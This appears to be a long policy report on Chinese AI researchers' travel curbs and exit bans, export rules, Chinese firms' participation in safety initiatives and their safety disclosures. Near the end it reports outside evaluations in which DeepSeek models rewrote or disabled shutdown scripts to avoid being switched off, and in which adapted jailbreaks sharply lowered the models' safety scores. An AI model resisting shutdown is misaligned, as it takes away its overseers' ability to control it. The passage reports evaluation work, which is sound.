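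An engineer who explains an unpublished training method at a workshop in London would probably break the technology trade rules if the method is on the draft export list and nobody has registered the export with MOFCOM. Once the engineer was back in China, MOFCOM could block the next trip. Discussing only a published paper would not be a violation.

It is harder to say what happens if the company had assured the engineer that it had registered. The company is normally the exporter, but the ban falls on a person, and Article 4 doesn't specify how officials should connect the two. It is also odd that the ban has no time limit, since someone who broke an export rule could wait longer to travel than someone who endangered national security while abroad.

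Officials justified the stricter rules partly by saying that some people had illegally transferred technology after leaving China, according to a machine translation of their Q&A carried by Zhitongcaijing (2026). They also mentioned phone fraud and cross-border gambling.

The exit-ban ground that covers unlawful conduct abroad could also affect a researcher who gives a talk in another country. Human Rights in China objects in its weekly brief (HRIC 2026) that officials can act on an embassy's report without a court, charges, a defence or a verdict, and that people won't know they can't leave again until they have come home. An ordinary talk about benchmarks shouldn't qualify, because the conduct must be unlawful, but the officials who impose the ban also decide whether the talk was unlawful.

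#### The older national security ground

Officials could already stop people from leaving China on security grounds before September. Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since July 2013, lets State Council departments bar any citizen from leaving who might endanger national security and interests. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese export control body, says the new regulations provide a clear legal basis for bans like those reported on the Manus founders. The regulations are clearer about technology cases, but the older law is broader because it doesn't require a violation. The limit that Song and Guan find in Article 4 therefore protects engineers less than it first appears to.

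#### Notice and remedies

Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress. In Chinese administrative law, this normally means asking for an official review and then going to court, although a ministry first reviews its own decisions.

The authority can skip the notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials could easily claim this in a case involving leaked AI technology, so an engineer might first hear of the ban from a border officer. People often discover existing bans that way, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), which republished a *Globe and Mail* report. Someone who doesn't know who imposed a ban, or why, will struggle to challenge it.

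#### Telling the truth about the trip

Article 3 also affects travellers who have never broken an export rule. Their stated reason for a trip must be true and lawful, and immigration officials can ask for documents and electronic data to check it. If a traveller lies, officials can refuse to issue travel documents or stop the person from leaving. An engineer who claims to be going on holiday but spends the week at a foreign laboratory runs this risk. The laboratory can help by describing the meeting accurately in its invitation, since Article 3 makes the issuer of an invitation responsible for its contents.

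### Approval, passports, bans and debriefings

The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that the May 2026 curbs require top researchers to give their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek. Bloomberg Law described people seeking approval from the authorities. Both accounts may be true, but a person can be subject to one control without the other.

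| Control | Who applies it | Effect | Known basis for private AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to travel | Government agencies | The person must ask before a trip | Press reports |
| Passport custody | The employer | The person must ask for the passport back | Press reports |
| Exit ban | A ministry, court or other body with the legal power | Border officers stop the person | Published law |
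| Debriefing | Government authorities | The person describes the trip and the people they met | Press reports |

The position is different for staff who hold state secrets, because the secrecy rules require them to get approval and report on their trips.

A chief scientist whose company keeps her passport may still need an agency's approval to travel to a conference after the company returns it. Even if the agency approves, a different ministry can impose an exit ban. But if she has her passport and goes to the airport without asking anyone, border officers have no reason to stop her unless a competent authority has formally imposed a ban. Song and Guan make this point about public officials, whose failure to get approval they treat as generally an internal matter. The same logic should apply even more strongly at a private company.

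Few chief scientists are likely to test it. The company could dismiss her, and a ministry could impose a ban before her next trip.

Private companies that hold their employees' passports may be breaking China's Passport Law, which forbids anyone to illegally withhold another person's passport. A company could argue that its staff handed theirs over willingly, but an engineer who wants to keep a very well-paid job would find it hard to refuse.

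Debriefing matters most to the foreigners in the meeting, who should assume that Chinese officials may hear who attended and what they discussed, including over dinner. This is a good reason not to describe an unfixed flaw in one's own model or repeat a third laboratory's secrets, but it is no reason to avoid a meeting about published research. Chinese participants may also say less if they know they will have to account for the conversation afterwards.

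### Why does Beijing want to keep them at home?

Officials reportedly have several motives, which explain some of the controls better than others. The 2025 advice partly reflected a fear that the United States might detain an AI executive. The *Journal* compared this risk with the case of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, whom Canada arrested in December 2018 at Washington's request. Meng didn't return to China until September 2021. The risk of detention is a good reason to warn people about the United States and countries that extradite to it, but it doesn't explain why a spouse would need approval for a short family holiday anywhere in the world.

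Officials also worry about leaks. Travel adds some risk because people carry laptops, talk carelessly and meet foreign intelligence officers who are skilled at gaining their trust, but an engineer can also disclose a training method on a video call from Hangzhou.

The later steps make most sense as a defence against foreign recruitment. ChinaTechNews mentions official fears that Western companies are poaching China's best AI engineers. A foreign company can't easily hire someone who needs permission to leave, and a researcher whose children have to stay in China will probably come back. 吳 reports that the official aim of including relatives is to prevent leaks through them, while outsiders speculate that the real aim is to stop whole families from leaving. This is unproven, but it would explain why the rule covers children, who are unlikely to have technical secrets to leak.

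Critics argue that the curbs will backfire. Nusca quotes Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, as saying "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent. Prior reports that Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks restricting skilled workers will do more damage than China's tighter limits on moving money abroad. InternetUA relays Bloomberg's suggestion that Chinese specialists with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers.

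That last objection is the most convincing, because officials restrict people only once they have become important, which gives an ambitious 25-year-old a reason to leave before anyone notices them. No public data yet show whether more young researchers are leaving.

Others object to the wording of the regulations. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said that officials can define security and criminal activities vaguely, and that outsiders will learn how they use the rules only from actual cases, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. The human rights group Safeguard Defenders counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025, a tenfold increase in five years. Exit bans have therefore become common, but a count of court verdicts is little help in assessing the bans that ministries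 impose over technology.

The government's defenders say critics exaggerate. The state-run *Global Times* called the regulations a refinement of existing rules. Guo Yongliang, a professor at the China People's Police University, stressed that they provide clearer ways to seek redress and better warnings about dangerous destinations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026).

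Ordinary travel has continued. The National Immigration Administration counted 192 million border crossings in the third quarter of 2026, 7.9 percent more than a year earlier, and mainland residents made about half of them. The regulations were in force for only the last 16 days of that quarter, though, and restrictions on even several thousand engineers wouldn't noticeably change a total that large. The defenders are right that China hasn't closed its borders, but that doesn't answer the complaint about AI staff, who face an approval requirement that isn't in the regulations.

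### Effects on meetings so far

There are very few documented cases of a travel curb stopping a meeting. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the founder of a major Chinese AI start-up cancelled a 2024 trip to the United States after instructions from Beijing. It also reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, but the Reuters summary of the report doesn't attribute his decision to an official order.

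No conference or safety meeting is publicly known to have lost a Chinese participant because of the 2026 approval requirement. This is weak evidence that the requirement has had no effect, because a researcher who fails to get approval will probably give the organisers a vague excuse, and organisers who hope to invite the same person next year won't publicise the reason. Organisers could learn more by comparing how many senior Chinese invitees accept now with how many accepted before 2026.

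The requirement also makes planning harder. Officials have published no deadline for answering a request, so an organiser can't know how early to send the invitation. For a meeting in London, it would be sensible to invite Chinese speakers several months ahead and ask each company to name a substitute.

### Meeting online or in China

None of the reported travel controls cover video calls, so a scientist who can't leave China can still join one. Laboratories can do much of their safety cooperation this way, including planning experiments, debating the wording of commitments and going through published results. Foreign testers can also use a Chinese model online while its engineers answer questions from Beijing.

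But the same rules on what people may share apply on a call. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation could move controlled technology or data across the border. Chinese data rules also count letting someone abroad view data stored in China as exporting it, so showing someone abroad users' chats by screen share is legally much like emailing the chats to them.

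Some work has to be done in person. If a testing institute keeps its most dangerous questions on computers with no internet connection, a Chinese engineer can't examine them by video. People are also more likely to admit a mistake to someone they have worked beside for a week than to a dozen people on a video call, any of whom could be recording.

Holding the event in China solves part of this problem, because restricted scientists can attend without leaving the country. Foreign visitors have to give an accurate reason for their visit, and a false statement in a visa application can lead to an entry ban of one to five years. The Chinese host is responsible for the accuracy of its invitation, which shouldn't, for example, describe an event as a trade fair if participants will be attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Immigration authorities can also refuse entry to people on China's countermeasure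 and "malicious entity" lists.

Some foreigners will be reluctant to visit China. In September 2026 the US State Department warned Americans to take more care in mainland China because of exit bans and the risk of unjust detention, according to Prior. China had detained the American political analyst Min Zin in June. Washington called the detention improper, while Beijing said Min was suspected of breaking Chinese law. A US government tester might therefore find it as hard to get permission to visit Beijing as a DeepSeek engineer does to visit London.

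The technology rules also apply to meetings in Beijing. If a Chinese engineer teaches an unpublished method to a British visitor who then flies home with it, officials could treat that as an export. The dual-use rules can apply even if the visitor never leaves China. CISTEC notes that foreigners who break export control laws could face an exit ban under the 2013 law.

A Chinese company can often get round the travel problem by sending someone less senior. For example, the chief scientist might join a London workshop by video while an engineer whom officials haven't restricted attends in person. Song and Guan recommend that companies set clear limits before such trips on what staff may discuss, and keep a written record. The engineer would then know what to refuse, and could show the record to the authorities if they asked about the trip afterwards.

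## How do political signals decide which safety initiatives companies join?

Chinese AI companies readily join safety initiatives organised by a Chinese official body, but seldom join those run by foreign governments. A safety initiative is a commitment, meeting, testing exercise or network meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Political signals are an obvious explanation, because no published rule specifically stops a company from signing a voluntary promise abroad, but they don't explain every case. One Chinese developer signed an international pledge at a summit where China didn't sign the ministerial statement, and DeepSeek's founder reportedly declined to attend a different summit even though a Chinese vice premier went.

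### What do companies look at?

Top leaders' speeches and meetings are the most influential signals. On 17 February 2025, Xi Jinping held a rare meeting with leading figures in Chinese technology and urged them to "show their talent", according to Free Malaysia Today's *China tells AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. Companies and investors both watch these occasions closely. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell about 7 percent that day after its founder did not appear in the television footage.

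Two months later, the Politburo, the Party's main decision-making committee, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). A founder who followed both events could reasonably conclude that Beijing wanted fast growth now and would want more safety work later.

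Official documents give more detail about which risks a company can safely discuss. China's most influential AI standards body released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a comprehensive account of how Chinese experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. The authorities released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to Zhang.

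Officials also show approval by attending events. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 as Xi's special envoy, although Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes the government delegation as low-key. Absence is harder to interpret, because a minister may miss an event out of disapproval or because of a scheduling conflict.

State media can welcome some safety proposals and attack others. On 18 September 2026, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) attacked American executives who had called for slower AI development, accusing them of trying to protect their market dominance. Five days later, the same newspaper quoted Chinese experts who welcomed the reported invitation for DeepSeek and Moonshot to address the UN Security Council. A company could infer that discussing AI risks at the UN was acceptable but endorsing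 an American call for a slowdown was unwise. However, *Global Times* is a combative tabloid, and a company would give more weight to an editorial in its parent, the *People's Daily*.

Companies can interpret an invitation from an official body more easily, since someone in government has already approved the event. In July 2026, the China Internet Association released a pact on how AI agents handle personal information, which Baidu and other companies joined, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November, a research institute under MIIT, the industry ministry, led 20 organisations in launching a broader agreement on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) names Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi among them.

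Direct advice from officials is the clearest signal, but it usually leaves no public record. The best-known example is the early 2025 warnings against travel to the United States. Officials also discouraged executives from visiting American allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary. But Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that foreigners were still welcome at China's own AI summit that summer, according to The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel*. So Chinese executives could meet foreigners in Shanghai with much less political risk than in San Francisco or Paris.

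Chinese scientists' speeches are a weaker guide for companies. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), compiled by MIRI, an American research group concerned about human extinction from AI, quotes Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warning the UN Security Council of that danger. Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy, but a company couldn't treat his view as the government's.

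### Why would a private company care?

A company that misjudges what officials want can lose far more than it would gain by signing a voluntary pledge. For example, if a foreign government invited MiniMax to promise to test its models for dangerous abilities, signing might reassure some foreign customers and investors. But if an official in Beijing disliked the idea, MiniMax's next model could wait longer for the CAC's approval.

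State customers add to the risk. A city government choosing between three similar models has little reason to pick the developer that has just annoyed a ministry. The officials who influence the contract may have no view on AI safety and avoid that developer only because the other two seem less trouble.

Companies also have to guess which initiatives are acceptable because Beijing's position is mixed. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that AI safety had moved up the government's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. A company's lawyer could cite the government's interest in safety as a reason to join a foreign initiative, or its concern with competition as a reason not to. The safest advice is to wait for a ministry or another large Chinese company to join first.

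This account is plausible, but it is inferred from companies' incentives. No major Chinese developer has publicly said that it joined or refused a particular safety initiative because of an official signal.

### Seven initiatives compared

The table covers seven initiatives for which there is at least some public evidence of what the government and the companies did.

| Initiative | Convener | Chinese government's stance | Chinese companies | What is known of the reason |
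|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | Took part in the summit but didn't sign the ministers' statement | Zhipu; later 01.AI and MiniMax | No public explanation |
| Domestic AI safety commitments, December 2024 | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, under MIIT's guidance | Supportive | 17, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent | Official sponsorship probably helped |
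| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | French government, with India as co-chair | Sent a vice premier and signed the final statement | 01.AI and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments on the sidelines; DeepSeek's founder reportedly declined to attend | Accounts of DeepSeek's reason differ |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai, 2025 and 2026 | Chinese government | Host | Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and many others in 2025 | Partly a trade fair |
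| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Indian government | Joined the final declaration | No leading developer is known to have made a safety commitment there | No public explanation; overlapped with Chinese New Year |
| UN Security Council meeting, September 2026 | France, as Council president | Spoke in favour of cooperation | DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly due to speak; Xinhua names neither as a speaker | No public explanation |
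| Convention on AI agents, Wuzhen, November 2026 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, under MIIT | Supportive | Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi | Also covers technical standards and access to markets |

The Seoul commitments asked companies to publish safety frameworks with concrete risk thresholds and to say what they would do when a model reached one. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. 01.AI and MiniMax joined around the Paris summit nine months later, so three Chinese developers have signed in all.

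The domestic commitments attracted nearly six times as many Chinese companies as the Seoul commitments. Concordia AI (2025), a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, listed the companies' endorsement of the domestic commitments among the main events of early 2025. Singer and colleagues call them a Chinese version of the Seoul commitments and see them as evidence that a foreign idea can spread in China once a domestic body adopts it.

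The Wuzhen convention is much less clearly a safety agreement. Its eight measures include better defences against attacks and more protection for users, but also common technical standards and faster adoption of agents in industry. A company might join mainly to influence the standards its products will have to meet.

In Shanghai, too, safety was only part of the attraction. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 conference, and Xi's remarks at the 2026 opening called for human wisdom and international consensus to guide AI (Chen and Gu, 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*). The same article praises Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that week, as the world's largest open model by number of parameters. At the conference, a developer can meet customers, officials and foreign visitors in one place without leaving China.

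China has also been building its own permanent venue. Governments signed an agreement on a global AI organisation in July 2026, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). This is evidently the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed at the 2025 conference. Companies might find it easier to join safety work there, but no joint test through the organisation is publicly known yet.

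### An approved channel, but for whom?

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's closest equivalent to an approved channel for talking to foreign safety institutes. Its leaders launched it in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who became its public champion, described it as equivalent to other countries' institutes and said it had government support.

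China had a practical reason to create the association. The United States, Britain and others had formed an international network of safety institutes that initially left China out. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the association as China's attempt to take part in that network.

The association's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two institutes under MIIT. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it had no apparent staff, research team or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The association's phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English.

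Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name puts development first. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a wish to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development as the priority at home.

The association makes contact with foreigners safer for Chinese professors. If a foreign institute invites Tsinghua researchers through the association to discuss how AI might escape human control, the researchers can point to the government's support for it. The association's launch document proposes early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", so an official would find it hard to object to the subject.

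Developers get less from the association. Singer and colleagues describe its members as universities, government-backed research centres and ministry institutes, so a company would have to take part through one of them or as a guest. The most promising link is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the MIIT institute behind the Wuzhen convention. It belongs to the association and works with the industry alliance that organised the domestic commitments. A foreign institute that wanted Alibaba or DeepSeek to adopt a common testing method could propose it to the academy, which has experience getting these companies to sign commitments.

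This route would lower the political risk, but the companies would still need the usual approvals for data and weights. The association's exact relationship with the government is also unclear, so officials could later decide that a project went too far and say they had never approved it.

So far the association has mostly represented China in discussions. The 2025 World AI Conference gave it a chance to meet foreign counterparts, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* warned that it faced obstacles to turning its ambition into influence. Its members have done some practical work with foreign partners. The Beijing academy, for instance, worked with Singapore on attacking models to find their weaknesses. No Chinese company is publicly known to have given a foreign institute an unreleased model through the association.

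### The government talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. On 24 September, a MOFCOM spokesperson said the two governments had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This was an unusually useful signal for companies because MOFCOM, which controls technology exports and could object to a developer's foreign safety work, was now discussing AI with Washington itself.

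During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to create a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that they published almost the same text but used different names for the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council kept "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the American term.

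The Chinese government also indicated which subjects it considered suitable for cooperation. According to *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), its summary of the talks said that AI should remain under human control and that the two countries could work together to prevent its misuse and abuse. A Chinese company that wanted to work with foreigners to stop criminals from using its models could now quote China's president in support.

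US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November meeting that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and a direct channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert.

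That gap affects companies as well as diplomats. If a Moonshot agent caused serious damage abroad, Moonshot might have to report the details to the CAC, and the Chinese government could then decide whether to tell Washington. The channel could make foreign governments better informed without giving Moonshot more freedom to talk to them.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This promise covers the conduct of armed forces and doesn't require developers to sign anything. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that new American restrictions on AI chips were already straining relations the next day.

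There is little sign that companies changed their behaviour. In the ten weeks between the Washington agreement and early December, no Chinese developer is publicly known to have joined a new foreign safety commitment or a joint test with an American institute. The Wuzhen convention came out in that period, but it was a domestic agreement like several before it.

The most interesting possible exception is DeepSeek's risk policy, which the company published two weeks after the Shenzhen meeting. Better relations may have made publication easier, but DeepSeek had signed the domestic safety commitments two years earlier, and the government had updated its own framework in September. The timing can't show which of these factors, if any, led to the policy's publication. Ten weeks is also a short time for a company to negotiate a test with a foreign government, and a lasting effect might not appear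 until well into 2027.

### Do signals really decide?

Chinese officials took part in the Seoul summit, but China didn't sign the ministers' statement. Zhipu still signed the Seoul commitments, so a company doesn't always need its government to sign first. But officials may have privately approved the signature or told Zhipu that they didn't mind, so the signature doesn't show that the company acted without permission.

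The Paris summit is a better test because several companies faced the same public signals. Beijing sent a vice premier and launched its safety association there. 01.AI and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, while DeepSeek's founder reportedly turned down his invitation. Public signals can't explain this difference, so the cause must be something specific to each company, such as private advice, commercial interests or the founder's preferences.

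Summaries of the *Wall Street Journal*'s report differ on whether officials' private guidance kept Liang from attending the summit in France. asiae.co.kr's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*, a Korean account, attributes his refusal to the guidance, while the Reuters account in Free Malaysia Today gives no reason for it. France is an American ally, so the guidance would have covered the trip if officials had already issued it. They would then have been discouraging Liang from attending a summit that the government had chosen to support, which is possible because the officials who worry about leaks aren't the ones who run China's diplomacy.

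#### Founders' own reluctance

Liang may simply not have wanted to go. He rarely appears in public, and his company had become world-famous only weeks before the summit. Reuters described a DeepSeek researcher's talk at the state-backed Wuzhen conference in November 2025 as the company's first public appearance since its success. DeepSeek had therefore avoided Chinese events as well as foreign ones for most of that year.

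Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, used to run Google's business in China and has spent years addressing foreign audiences. He and Liang would probably react differently to an invitation to Paris, whatever officials told them.

Liang's reluctance to appear in public can't fully explain DeepSeek's choices, though, because he attended Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs a week after missing the Paris summit. A shy Chinese founder can refuse the French president more easily than the Chinese president, so Liang's choice of events still reflects political power, even if nobody told him to avoid Paris.

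#### Commercial priorities

Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax were start-ups competing for attention and investment. Signing the Seoul commitments put each on the same list as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft and required very little of them immediately. DeepSeek was much more focused on research at the time and needed the publicity less.

Alibaba is the main difficulty for this explanation. It sells cloud services around the world and should have wanted foreign customers to trust its models, yet it signed only the domestic commitments. The public record doesn't show why. Alibaba may have thought its reputation was already good enough, or it may have had more to lose at home after going through the regulatory crackdown.

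Commercial interests explain Chinese developers' absence from the New Delhi summit fairly well. India has banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps since 2020, so Chinese developers had little chance of winning customers there. The summit also fell in the week of Chinese New Year, when many Chinese offices close. Official hostility to the summit is a poor explanation, because the Chinese government joined the final declaration.

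#### American restrictions

American policy makes some partnerships difficult regardless of what Beijing wants. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and, since January 2025, Zhipu are on the US Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology. Being listed doesn't forbid conversations about safety, but an American laboratory's lawyers may still prefer to avoid them. Singer and colleagues also point to proposed American laws against joint AI research with China and to officials' concern that safety cooperation could improve Chinese weapons.

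These restrictions probably explain much of the lack of joint work with American institutes, but not why so few Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, which Britain and South Korea organised and which required no American technology. 01.AI and MiniMax signed shortly after Washington added Zhipu to its list, so the tougher American policy evidently didn't deter them.

#### Who got an invitation?

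A Chinese company may be absent from a safety initiative because it wasn't invited. The network of safety institutes initially excluded China, so China's absence from its early joint tests doesn't show Chinese reluctance. It also isn't clear whether the organisers of the Seoul commitments invited Alibaba or DeepSeek, which was little known outside the industry in May 2024. Comparing the three Chinese signatures on foreign commitments with the 17 on domestic ones is fair only if all 17 companies had the chance to sign both.

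DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent signed the domestic commitments, so their absence from the Seoul list can't mean that they rejected public safety promises altogether. But the domestic pledge differed from the Seoul pledge in its organiser, language, audience and likely consequences, and the companies may have cared about any of these.

#### Two empty seats at the Security Council

Most of the obstacles seem to have been absent for the Security Council meeting in September 2026. *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two sources told Reuters DeepSeek was due to speak. State media approved, and Beijing has traditionally preferred to discuss global AI rules at the UN. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the meeting that countries should cooperate and give equal weight to development and security.

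Yet Xinhua's reports don't mention DeepSeek or Moonshot, even though its *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the speeches by Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the three American companies in some detail. A Chinese state news agency would be very unlikely to leave out two Chinese companies that had addressed the Council, so they very probably didn't speak.

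If so, an approving article in state media wasn't enough to get them to speak. The CAC was reportedly investigating both companies that month over the data that Anthropic said they had leaked. Their executives may have been too busy with the inquiry, or unwilling to answer questions about it in New York. They might also have lacked permission to travel or an American visa, or the invitation may have fallen through. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*, a preview of the meeting, lists only the heads of American companies among the executives due to speak, so the Chinese companies may have been a late addition.

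#### Vetoes and encouragement

These cases suggest that Beijing can more easily keep a company out of a foreign initiative than get it to join by signaling approval. Despite encouraging public signals, DeepSeek's founder reportedly declined to attend the Paris AI summit, and DeepSeek and Moonshot apparently didn't address the Security Council. Official sponsorship seems much more effective for domestic initiatives, perhaps because a ministry institute can ask each company directly and the company will need the ministry's goodwill later.

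The evidence that Chinese authorities veto companies' participation in safety initiatives is weaker than many accounts suggest. The clearest reported instruction concerns a founder who cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024, and no public account links the trip to safety. No Chinese laboratory is publicly known to have endorsed the American call for a slowdown that *Global Times* attacked. But a company trying to catch up with its American rivals would have had good reason to ignore the call even if state media had praised it.

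To learn more, a foreign organiser could offer Chinese companies an identically worded commitment that requires no travel, inviting some directly and others through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. If companies signed only when the academy asked, official sponsorship would be the most likely reason. If Zhipu and MiniMax signed either way while DeepSeek refused both invitations, the companies' own preferences would matter more.

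## What do Chinese AI companies disclose abroad in practice?

Chinese developers publish whole models much more readily than evidence of how those models could be misused. Chinese law explains only part of this. Before October 2026, it did little to stop companies from releasing model weights, and a few Chinese organisations have published results on dangerous capabilities without any known penalty. Most companies seem to publish little safety evidence because nobody requires it and because it attracts few customers.

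### From weights to incident reports

At least seven Chinese developers release capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American study of the national security risks of Chinese AI. Some also publish technical reports, as DeepSeek did for V3 and Moonshot for Kimi K3.

Safety results are much rarer. The best-known early ones are in DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, which the journal *Nature* published in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released the weights. DeepSeek tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and its own questions, in several languages and with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of an OpenAI model from May 2024, and said its external filters improved it considerably. The tests mostly checked whether R1 would give harmful answers and were much less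 informative about how well it could hack or help someone make a weapon.

After comments from the foreign journal's reviewers, DeepSeek disclosed more about safety and training data than it had at launch. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, quotes DeepSeek's statement that it did not intentionally train on OpenAI's output in the final phase of pre-training, though some web pages it had collected contained a lot of that output. The Stanford researchers still couldn't tell which data DeepSeek had crawled itself and which came from existing datasets.

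Companies have been slower to publish risk frameworks. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published one with Concordia AI in July 2025, as well as results from tests for severe risks. Around that time, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Z.ai, a signatory, had still not published a framework in June 2026, although publishing one was among the commitments. DeepSeek, which never signed, published its risk policy that December.

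Public accounts of incidents are the hardest disclosures to find. OpenAI regularly reports on cases where it has stopped malicious use of its models, but no major Chinese developer is known to publish anything similar. A company can meet its duties to tell officials and customers about an incident without publishing a full account.

### DeepSeek pays for an outside test

*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published by Concordia AI on 26 November 2026, contains the most detailed safety results for a DeepSeek model. It covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed the tests and ran them through an online connection, and says DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings.

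The testers compared DeepSeek's model with its April predecessor and with Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They found it less dangerous than the strongest open and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help people with laboratory problems.

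Its safeguards were weaker than that suggests. When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. To avoid being switched off, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases without external guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Downloaded weights do not include these guardrails.

A month earlier, a Beijing group called Fangcun had tested a smaller model, V4.1 Flash-1017, without DeepSeek's money or special access. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations through the public interface. When warned of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, but in only 2 percent when told explicitly to allow the shutdown. Both groups found that the models often seemed to recognise a test, so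 these percentages may not reflect the models' behaviour in ordinary use.

DeepSeek was quite candid here. It published hacking and biology results, which a cautious lawyer might class as security information, and anyone abroad can read the English summary. However, the results were fairly reassuring about the model's abilities, and they were late. V4.1 Flash-1017 came out on 17 October, which suggests that the "0813" in the larger model's name means 13 August. If so, users had the model for more than three months before they could read the assessment.

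### Four developers compared

The table covers recent models from four companies. Something missing from public view may still exist inside the company.

| Developer and model | Public | Not known to be public |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro 0813 | Outside results in five risk areas; company risk policy since December 2026 | Dangerous-capability results from before launch |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and 5.3 | An American government assessment of GLM-5.2; comparison results for GLM-5.3 from Concordia AI | A full safety framework, as of June 2026; Z.ai's own dangerous-capability results |
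| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Weights and technical report; British and American cyber test; comparison results from Concordia AI | A full safety framework; Moonshot's own dangerous-capability results |
| Alibaba, Qwen series | Some results on how often models misbehave | A full safety framework, as of June 2026 |

Most of the middle column's evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from outsiders. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. The model was potentially harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

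### How outsiders keep score

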